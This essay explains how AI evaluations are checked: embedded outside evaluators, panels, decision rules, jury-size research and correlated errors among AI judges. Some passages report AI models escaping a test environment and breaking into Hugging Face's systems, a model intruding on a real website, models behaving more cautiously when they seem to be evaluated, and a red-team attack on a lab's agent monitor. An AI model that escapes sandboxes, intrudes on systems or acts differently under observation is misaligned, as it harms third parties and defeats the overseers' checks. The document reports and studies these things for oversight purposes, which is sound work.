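# Verifying AI evaluations: single evaluators, panels, and protection from pressure

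## Who checks AI evaluations, and what a good check must achieve

An AI evaluation is a test or investigation that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, or about how safely a company builds and uses it. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a red-teaming exercise (in which people try to make the system misbehave), or a longer study of one danger, such as cyberattacks. Frontier AI developers, the companies with the most capable systems, run many evaluations themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model. In verification, an outside evaluator, either a person or an organisation, checks whether an evaluation is correct, or whether a claim the company bases on it is true.

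Suppose a company announces that its new model would not help a novice build a biological weapon. Anyone checking that claim has to find out whether the model can provide useful information that a novice could not find with a search engine, whether its safeguards still work when someone repeatedly rewords a refused request, and whether the company tested the same version it is about to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the developer Anthropic, says that whether people can misuse an AI system to build such a weapon depends on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them.

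The company holds nearly all the evidence on these questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare developers who vouch for their own safety to pupils "checking their own homework", an approach with a poor record in other industries. They argue that more openness would only partly help, because many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. When they wrote, in January 2026, most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. An outsider often cannot tell from these under what exact conditions the company ran a test, whether the result carries over to other conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Amodei has conceded as much about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted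 in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

All of this can happen without bad faith. If a team is close to a launch date and eleven of its twelve test results are reassuring, it has to decide how much space to give the twelfth, and the launch date may influence that decision.

### Who does the checking

The field is small, and the same names recur from one company's reports to the next. These are the main bodies in late 2026:

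- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. It also carried out the first investigations inside AI companies.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and investigates incidents.
- Redwood Research, also a non-profit, works on keeping control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy.
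- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests models for biological risk.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which means AI models covertly working against their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended.
- Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests what models can do in cyberattacks.
- Goodfire, a company, studies the internal workings of models.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

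Demand for AI evaluators is growing faster than the supply of qualified people. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Some rules already exist. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outside evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

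### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. The developer gave them access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and they sent it questions and tasks through an API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. OpenAI has supported such tests before release since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reported that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as partners.

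An evaluator can learn a lot this way about how a model responds, but very little about the company around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the final version. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff use a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the monitors, controls and working habits around a model as on the model itself. Models may also detect that they are being tested.

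Embedded assessment is meant to close these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as evaluation by independent outsiders whose access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents is comparable to that of employees doing similar work. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices, as inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production have long worked on site. To check the weapon claim, an evaluator with only API access can ask the model for help and record the refusals. An embedded evaluator could also find out whether the company keeps a version that doesn't refuse, who can use it, and how many alarming requests the company's own monitoring missed.

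Charnock and colleagues describe two early embedded assessments, both of them limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, spending six days on site. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

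Soon after, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team is to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who work among a bank's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft signalled general support. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible, including editorial control and access comparable to that of senior employees.

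The White House followed on 29 September with an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company is to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

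Practice has partly moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing pilots with four outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but noted that OpenAI tied them to the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, agreed that there is a gap, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access goes beyond what outsiders have generally had but is not comparable to an employee's.

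### Accuracy, consistency and resistance to pressure

Access is only a means of checking an evaluation. It is not itself evidence, a distinction that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. A check can fail in ways that more access won't fix, so it helps to distinguish three qualities of a good check.

Accuracy means that the verdict is right. An evaluator of the weapon claim can wrongly clear a model that would help a novice, or wrongly raise an alarm over one that would not. Competent people make both mistakes, though the first is likely to do far more harm. In August 2026 OpenAI described an outside cyber test in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and one model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target.

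The model can also distort the result. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A model that was also more cautious with known evaluators would look safer on the weapon question than it is.

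Consistency means that another competent evaluator, with the same claim and the same access, would reach the same verdict. This is hard to guarantee because, as Krywko points out, the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. For example, one evaluator might count it as help if the model tidies up public references for a novice, while another might count only help that gets the novice past a step where they would otherwise fail. Both positions are defensible, but they could lead to opposite verdicts on the same transcripts. A company that knows this can look for a lenient evaluator, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. Even so, agreement alone is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because two evaluators who use the same flawed set of questions can reach the same wrong verdict.

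Resistance to pressure means that the evaluator reaches and publishes its verdict even when the verdict is unwelcome. Pressure is any reward, threat or dependence that gives an evaluator a reason to soften, delay or withhold a finding, and it need not be hostile. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and make friends they would rather not criticise. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some evaluators face the opposite suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that they have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

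Independence also depends on equipment and money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by the freedom to judge and report without undue influence. It adds two conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they have the means to continue over time. An evaluator may be free to publish anything and still depend on computing power that a supplier can withdraw.

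### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A company that says outsiders have checked its weapon claim could mean quite different things.

The company could give the model and the claim to a single organisation, perhaps in practice a single specialist, who designs the tests, runs them and reports the results. METR's pilot at Anthropic, which involved one employee, came close to this. If a lone evaluator misjudges what a novice already knows, nobody else is in a position to notice.

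It could mean several people inside one organisation. For example, three biologists with the same employer might read the same transcripts and grade them separately. They may well catch each other's mistakes, but they work under one contract with the company and probably use one test design, and one director signs off the report. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is likewise one organisation, though it has six members, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

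It could mean several organisations that each answer a different question. One tests what the model knows about biology, a second tries to get past the safeguards, and a third looks into whether a thief or a careless employee could get hold of an unprotected version. The company's claim depends on all three answers, but nobody checks any of them twice. If the second organisation is wrong about the safeguards, the other two have no reason to find out. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, the feasibility of wet-lab planning, and offensive cybersecurity. Of these, only the wet-lab work bears directly on a claim about biological weapons.

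It could also mean that several organisations judge the same question. Each receives the whole claim, does its own work and reaches its own verdict on whether the model would help a novice. Someone then has to combine the verdicts or publish them side by side. From here on, "panel" means two or more evaluators who judge the same question. The three biologists in one organisation are a panel, and so are three separate organisations, but the biologists have far more in common. Organisations that divide the scope between them are not a panel. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter seem to want both arrangements. They want several organisations spread across risk areas, and they want evaluators to be able to share how their conclusions differ, which for the weapon claim requires at least two evaluators to have judged it.

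The number of organisations on a report is a poor guide to which arrangement produced it. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members of the international network of government institutes did in its three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, while Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Kenyan staff are co-authors of the resulting report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model. Kenya's work contributed to the evaluation but did not provide a second, separate verdict.

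## Choosing how many evaluators and how to combine their verdicts

Setting up a panel requires choosing how many evaluators to appoint and a decision rule for combining their verdicts into one. The rule might follow the majority, require unanimity for a finding, or let any single evaluator raise a flag. If the evaluators are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another, probability theory gives exact error rates for each choice. Real evaluators often make mistakes on the same cases, which usually makes a panel less useful than the figures below suggest.

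### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each evaluator independently judges the biological weapon claim correctly with probability p. In a panel of three, the majority is right if all three members are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because any one of the three could be the member who errs. For p = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.512 and 0.384, so the panel is right with probability 0.896.

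For any odd number of evaluators n, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half of them are right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of evaluators who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k evaluators out of n.

| Evaluators | Majority is right if each has p = 0.8 | Majority is right if each has p = 0.4 |
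|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.267 |

The gains shrink quickly because two extra evaluators can change the verdict only if the existing members are split by one vote. Adding two evaluators to a panel of 2m − 1 changes the chance of a correct verdict by C(2m − 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1). At p = 0.8, going from one evaluator to three adds 0.096, from three to five adds 0.046, and from seven to nine adds 0.014. With a fixed budget, it may be better to give one evaluator more time or better access. A single evaluator who is right 90% of the time does slightly better than three who are each right 80% of the time.

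When p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative and every addition makes the panel worse. This could easily happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a model gives useful weapons advice only when prompted skilfully, and the evaluators are poor at prompting. Each will probably clear the dangerous model, and a majority vote of nine will clear it more often than a single evaluator would. An evaluator who is right 80% of the time overall may still be wrong more than half the time on the hardest cases, which are often the ones that matter. It makes sense to test a panel's members on models with known faults before enlarging the panel.

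If a coin toss settles disagreements, two evaluators are right exactly as often as one. But when they disagree, whoever commissioned them learns that one of them is wrong, which a single evaluator can't reveal. At p = 0.8, they disagree 32% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. A second evaluator is therefore worth having if a disagreement leads to more work, such as getting a third opinion.

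Condorcet's theorem also implies that a large enough group of better-than-chance voters is almost certain to be right. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry that surveys this literature, calls that conclusion controversial, along with the claim that larger groups are always more reliable. Much of the later work replaces Condorcet's assumptions with more realistic ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) dropped the assumption of independence and proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

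### Which decision rule suits which cost of error

Clearing a dangerous model and raising an alarm over a harmless one have very different consequences, so someone checking a safety claim usually can't treat the two mistakes alike, as Condorcet's calculation does. We therefore need two probabilities to describe each evaluator's accuracy. Suppose three independent evaluators each catch a real fault with probability 0.7 and raise a false alarm over a sound model with probability 0.1.

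If a single flag is enough, the panel misses a fault only when all three members miss it, which has probability 0.3³ = 0.027. It avoids a false alarm only when none of the three flags a fault, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If all three must agree, the panel catches a real fault with probability 0.7³ and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1³. The majority figures come from Condorcet's formula, with p = 0.7 for real faults and p = 0.1 for false alarms. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 have the fault.

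| Rule | Catches a real fault | Raises a false alarm | Faults missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 0.700 | 0.100 | 30 | 90 |
| Any single flag | 0.973 | 0.271 | 3 | 244 |
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.028 | 22 | 25 |
| Unanimity | 0.343 | 0.001 | 66 | 1 |

Majority rule misses fewer faults and raises fewer false alarms than the single evaluator. None of the three panel rules is clearly best, because those that catch more faults also raise more false alarms.

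The best rule depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. Switching from majority rule to the any-flag rule catches about 19 more faulty models in this batch but adds about 219 false alarms, so the switch is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Unanimity is best only if a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a missed fault. These thresholds depend on how common the fault is. If half of all models had it, the any-flag rule would be best once a missed fault was about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

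For the weapon claim, a miss could lead to many deaths and a false alarm might cause a few weeks' delay, so the any-flag rule looks right, especially if a flag only leads to a closer examination. A public finding that a company misled its customers is harder to take back, so requiring a majority seems more sensible there. An organiser can use both rules in sequence, letting any member trigger a re-examination and leaving the final finding to the majority.

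The any-flag rule doesn't suit large panels, however. With the same evaluators, a panel of five would wrongly flag 41% of sound models, and a panel of nine would wrongly flag 61%. People would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Under majority rule, a larger panel catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms. With five members, it catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of sound models.

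All of this assumes that the members report what they found. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous acquittal is itself a reason for suspicion.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Some questions call for a number instead of a yes or no. For example, evaluators might estimate what share of novices could complete a difficult laboratory step with the model's help. The natural way to combine such estimates is to average them, and how much averaging helps depends on where the errors come from.

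Each evaluator's estimate is the true value plus two errors: a bias b that all the evaluators share, and a random error that differs from one evaluator to the next and has a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Averaging n estimates partly cancels the random errors, reducing their typical size to s/√n. The shared bias is unchanged because every estimate contains it. The typical error of the average is therefore √(b² + s²/n).

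Suppose the true share is 40%, but all the evaluators recruit volunteers who are less motivated than a real attacker, which makes their estimates 10 points too low. Random error adds about 12 points in either direction. One evaluator is typically off by 15.6 points, the average of four by 11.7, and the average of nine by 10.8. Adding more evaluators never brings the typical error below 10 points. The average of nine also looks misleadingly precise, because it will usually lie within about four points of 30%, the wrong answer. An organiser who suspects a shared bias would do better to have one evaluator recruit different volunteers than to add five who recruit the same ones.

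Damages awarded by juries follow the same pattern. *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), which a group of jury researchers filed with the US Supreme Court, quotes a calculation by the psychologists Valerie Hans and Neil Vidmar. They compare jury awards with the average award the whole community would make if everyone had heard the case. More than two-thirds of 12-person juries come close to this average, compared with half of six-person juries, and the smaller juries are four times as likely to make extremely high or low awards. The mean award is the same for both sizes. Doubling the jury makes its awards more predictable, but if the community misjudges a type of injury, 12 jurors will reproduce that misjudgment more reliably than six.

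### Members who work less hard

The theorem assumes that p doesn't change with the size of the panel, but Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, argued that it does. Following a trial closely takes effort, and jurors in a larger jury have less reason to make that effort because the others will probably reach the right verdict anyway. A larger jury can therefore decide worse than a smaller one.

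Each member's incentive to be careful weakens quickly as the panel grows. A member's vote changes a majority verdict only if the others are evenly divided. When the others are each right with probability 0.8, this happens 32% of the time in a panel of three, 15% in a panel of five and under 5% in a panel of nine. A little slacking can also cancel the benefit of a panel. If three members let their accuracy slip from 0.80 to 0.71, their majority verdict is no better than that of one evaluator who stays at 0.80. Nine evaluators who slip to 0.70 do about as well as three who stay at 0.80, at about three times the price.

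Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, replied that this result depends on how the jurors coordinate. Mukhopadhaya considered the case in which all jurors behave alike, but there are other, equally plausible equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which no juror gains by deviating) in which jurors behave differently from one another. In these, accuracy rises to a maximum at a certain jury size and then stays level as the jury grows. This is a milder problem than a fall in accuracy, though the extra members still contribute nothing.

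Evaluators' effort is also easier to check than jurors'. No one can see how closely a juror paid attention, and the jury announces a single verdict. Each evaluator can sign a separate report with their own tests and transcripts, which lets readers see how much work they did. A panel that publishes only a joint verdict loses this advantage. Letting members confer before they have written anything down also weakens it, because a member who has done little can then borrow findings from one who has done a lot.

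### Members who vote strategically

Criminal courts require unanimity because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring more votes to convict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Under unanimity, the probability of such a conviction never approaches zero, however large the jury. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the problem, calls this the "Jury Paradox".

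Suppose the three evaluators from the table form a panel that reports a fault only if all three do. Suppose also that half of all models have the fault and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The vote of an evaluator who has found nothing matters only if the other two have both reported a fault, because otherwise the panel clears the model anyway. Two honest reports are 49 times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't (0.7² against 0.1²), while the evaluator's own clean result is only three times as likely if the model is sound (0.9 against 0.3). So when the vote matters, the odds are about 16 to 1 that the fault is real, and the evaluator has a reason to report a fault that they did not find.

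If all three reason like this, their reports become much less informative. In equilibrium, an evaluator who finds nothing still reports a fault about 42% of the time. The unanimous panel raises a false alarm with probability 10.8%, compared with 0.1% if everyone voted honestly. Under majority rule, the same evaluators have no reason to misreport, and the probability of a false alarm is 2.8%. Majority rule also catches 78.4% of real faults, compared with 56.3% for the unanimous panel.

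This argument is weaker when the rule suits the relative seriousness of the two errors. For these three evaluators, honest voting is in each member's interest under exactly the conditions that make the rule the best of the three rules. If false alarms are serious enough to justify unanimity, an evaluator who found nothing should say so, even knowing that the other two disagree. Under the any-flag rule, an evaluator who is alone in finding a fault might keep quiet if both errors were equally serious, but not if a miss is serious enough to justify the rule. Honest voting may stop being in a member's interest when an organiser picks a rule for appearance's sake, or when members weigh the errors differently from the organiser.

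Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that simple voting models leave out features of real trials that favor unanimity. Jurors talk to each other before they vote, so they don't need to guess what the others think. A split jury also leads to a mistrial rather than an automatic acquittal, so a juror who holds out isn't setting the defendant free.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this theory experimentally in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision, varying whether conviction took a majority or unanimity and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. So people do seem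 to vote this way, but it is much less clear how much this damages the final verdict.

An organiser can reduce the temptation by collecting each member's findings in writing before anyone knows what the others found, and by publishing each member's findings separately. An evaluator who must defend a report with their name on it has something at stake even when the vote doesn't decide the outcome.

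### Evidence from juries of six and twelve

Juries are panels of people, and researchers have studied the effect of their size since the 1970s, largely because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Williams v. Florida*. The defendant had asked for 12 jurors instead of the six that Florida provided in all but capital cases, and the Court ruled against him by seven votes to one. It reasoned that a jury need only be large enough to promote discussion, resist outside intimidation and have a fair chance of representing the community. The Court thought six jurors could do this as well as 12, and it cited six "experiments" as evidence that juries of both sizes reached the same results.

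Smith and Saks (2008) examined the six items in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury* and found no usable evidence in any of them. One was a judge's impression that his five-person juries had behaved no differently. Another covered 43 civil cases in Massachusetts but relied on the opinions of a court clerk and three lawyers, and a third only summarised it. The others were an announcement of a planned test in New Jersey, an article about saving money, and a passage quoting someone else's speculation.

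Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether five jurors were enough. A five-person jury had convicted the manager of an Atlanta adult cinema of a misdemeanour. All the justices agreed that five was too few, but for different reasons. Justice Powell wrote simply that "a line has to be drawn somewhere," while Justice Blackmun reviewed the research published since *Williams* and found substantial doubt about juries smaller than six. As Calabresi and colleagues point out, most of those studies compared juries of six with juries of 12, so they were evidence against the six-person juries that the Court continued to allow.

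The fullest summary of the research is *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997). Saks and Marti searched for every empirical comparison of six- and 12-member juries and pooled the results of the 17 studies they found, which covered 2,061 juries and some 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, and more often hung (failed to agree on a verdict). They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately, though Saks and Marti were less sure of this.

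These findings don't show whether the verdicts were right. Researchers can count hung juries far more easily than mistaken verdicts, because real trials have no independent record of the correct verdict. In *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, Roper ran 110 mock juries with nearly 1,000 jurors and also found that larger juries hang more often, but he left open how far this prevents wrong verdicts. A hung jury may have avoided a mistake, or one stubborn member may have blocked a correct verdict. The jury research is therefore good evidence that size changes how a group behaves, but only indirect evidence for Condorcet's claim about accuracy.

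Much of the criticism of six-person juries also comes from the same people. Michael Saks co-wrote the meta-analysis and the 2008 article, and he signed the 2026 brief, which argues for one side in a pending case. In June the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom six jurors convicted of practising with a suspended licence (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). Florida replied that the Court had decided *Williams* correctly, and that overruling it would endanger thousands of convictions in six states. The justices have also let the federal government join the oral argument (Law360, *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*).

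The best-supported difference between jury sizes is that larger juries are more likely to include members of a minority. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, 72% of randomly drawn 12-person juries will include at least one of its members (1 − 0.9¹²), but 47% of six-person juries will. Calabresi and colleagues compare this with a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where a quarter of the people called for jury service were Black. In those trials, 2.1% of the 12-person juries had no Black member, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries.

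The same arithmetic applies to rare skills. Suppose that one qualified evaluator in ten would notice that a model's refusals disappear when someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. A panel of three chosen without regard to this skill would include such a person only 27% of the time, and a panel of nine would include one 61% of the time. An AI company is unlikely to admit nine evaluators, so the organiser of a panel of three has to work out beforehand which skills the question requires and appoint people who have them.

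## Checking whether evaluators make the same mistakes

The error rates in the previous section apply to evaluators whose errors are independent. Real evaluators often make mistakes on the same cases, sometimes because a case is hard and sometimes because they all approach it the same way. When errors are correlated like this, a panel of nine can provide little more information than a panel of two.

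### The effective number of evaluators

The correlation r between two evaluators' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the evaluators err on exactly the same cases. Its effect is easiest to see when a panel averages numerical estimates. Averaging n estimates with independent errors divides the variance (the square of the typical error) by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the errors cancel less well, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel is then only as precise as a smaller number of fully independent evaluators, its effective number:

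effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In a real panel, some pairs of evaluators are more alike than others, and r is the mean over all pairs. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same street tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from a thousand interviews in ten streets than from a thousand across the country.

| Mean correlation r | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Upper limit (1/r) |
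|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of evaluators never exceeds 1/r, however large the panel. At r = 0.4, a panel of a thousand is equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent evaluators, and a panel of three already reaches two-thirds of that limit.

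### A shared blind spot

The formula gives the variance of an average. It is only a rough guide to how often a majority vote is right, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose each evaluator is right on 80% of cases, but they all get the same 10% of cases wrong. Perhaps they all write their prompts in English, and some models' safeguards fail only in other languages. On the remaining 90% of cases, the evaluators err independently, and each is right with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those cases, which is 86.9% of all cases. A majority of nine is right on 89.9% of all cases, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

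The evaluators' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.44, but a quite different pattern produces the same figure. Suppose 64% of cases are so easy that every evaluator gets them right, while on the other 36% each evaluator has only a 44% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each evaluator is still right on 80% of cases overall, but on the hard cases a majority vote does worse than a single evaluator.

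| Pattern of errors | 1 evaluator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 10% of cases defeat everyone | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| 36% of cases are harder than a coin toss | 80% | 79.0% | 77.2% |

The last two rows have the same effective numbers, 1.6 for a panel of three and 2.0 for a panel of nine, but enlarging the panel helps in one case and hurts in the other.

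A shared blind spot also weakens the rule that any single flag is enough. If 10% of faults are invisible to all three evaluators, and each still catches 70% of faults overall, together they miss 11% under that rule, compared with 2.7% if they were independent. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. When three evaluators with 80% accuracy all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time if they are independent, but only 86% of the time with the blind spot.

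### Nine AI judges worth about two

The best measurements of correlated errors come from studies of AI judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of AI systems. A model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so shared mistakes are much easier to count among models than among human evaluators.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

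The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of the judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On the 319 pairs where the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent.

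The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%, 91.2% to 88.7% and 95.5% to 92.7%.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by scoring every judge's answers. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the original pairs, 4.5 points below the panel. An organiser who doesn't know which evaluator is best would therefore still gain something from appointing several.

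Kohli also tried other ways of combining the same votes. One established method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. It scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, because judges that share mistakes agree with each other and so look reliable. Giving more weight to judges with a better record scored 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Across all four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Another method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

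Picking judges from different developers didn't help much either. Two models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

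Some of these errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli accepts that the errors of newer models may overlap less.

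### A similar panel that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a panel with nearly the same effective number of independent judges. The Amazon team used the panel to check the labels on 12,726 artificially generated product descriptions. Each judge read a description and a proposed detail, such as a laptop stand's colour, and decided whether the text supported the detail, contradicted it or left it open. The team combined seven models with three differently worded prompts to make 21 judge configurations. The configurations' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet their majority vote matched the reference answers 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

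The task probably accounts for part of the difference. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is usually a matter of fact, while people often disagree about what one sentence implies about another. Fewer of Amazon's cases seem to have fooled every judge, which matters because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges make. An expert checked 100 of the cases on which all 21 configurations agreed and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, but Kohli's judges were wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous.

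The team's method for setting the reference answers also favours the panel. The program that generated each product also labelled it, and an expert reviewed only the 11.1% of cases where the panel's majority contradicted that label. The team accepted the label in the other 88.9% without review, so the panel was automatically counted as right in those cases and any dissenting judge as wrong. The team's audit of 400 accepted cases implies that about 2.4% of all accepted labels were wrong. Counting those cases against the panel lowers its accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's accuracy could then be from 90% to 94%, depending on how it voted on the mislabelled cases. The panel probably still leads, since a typical judge also voted with the majority on those cases, but its lead may be smaller than three points.

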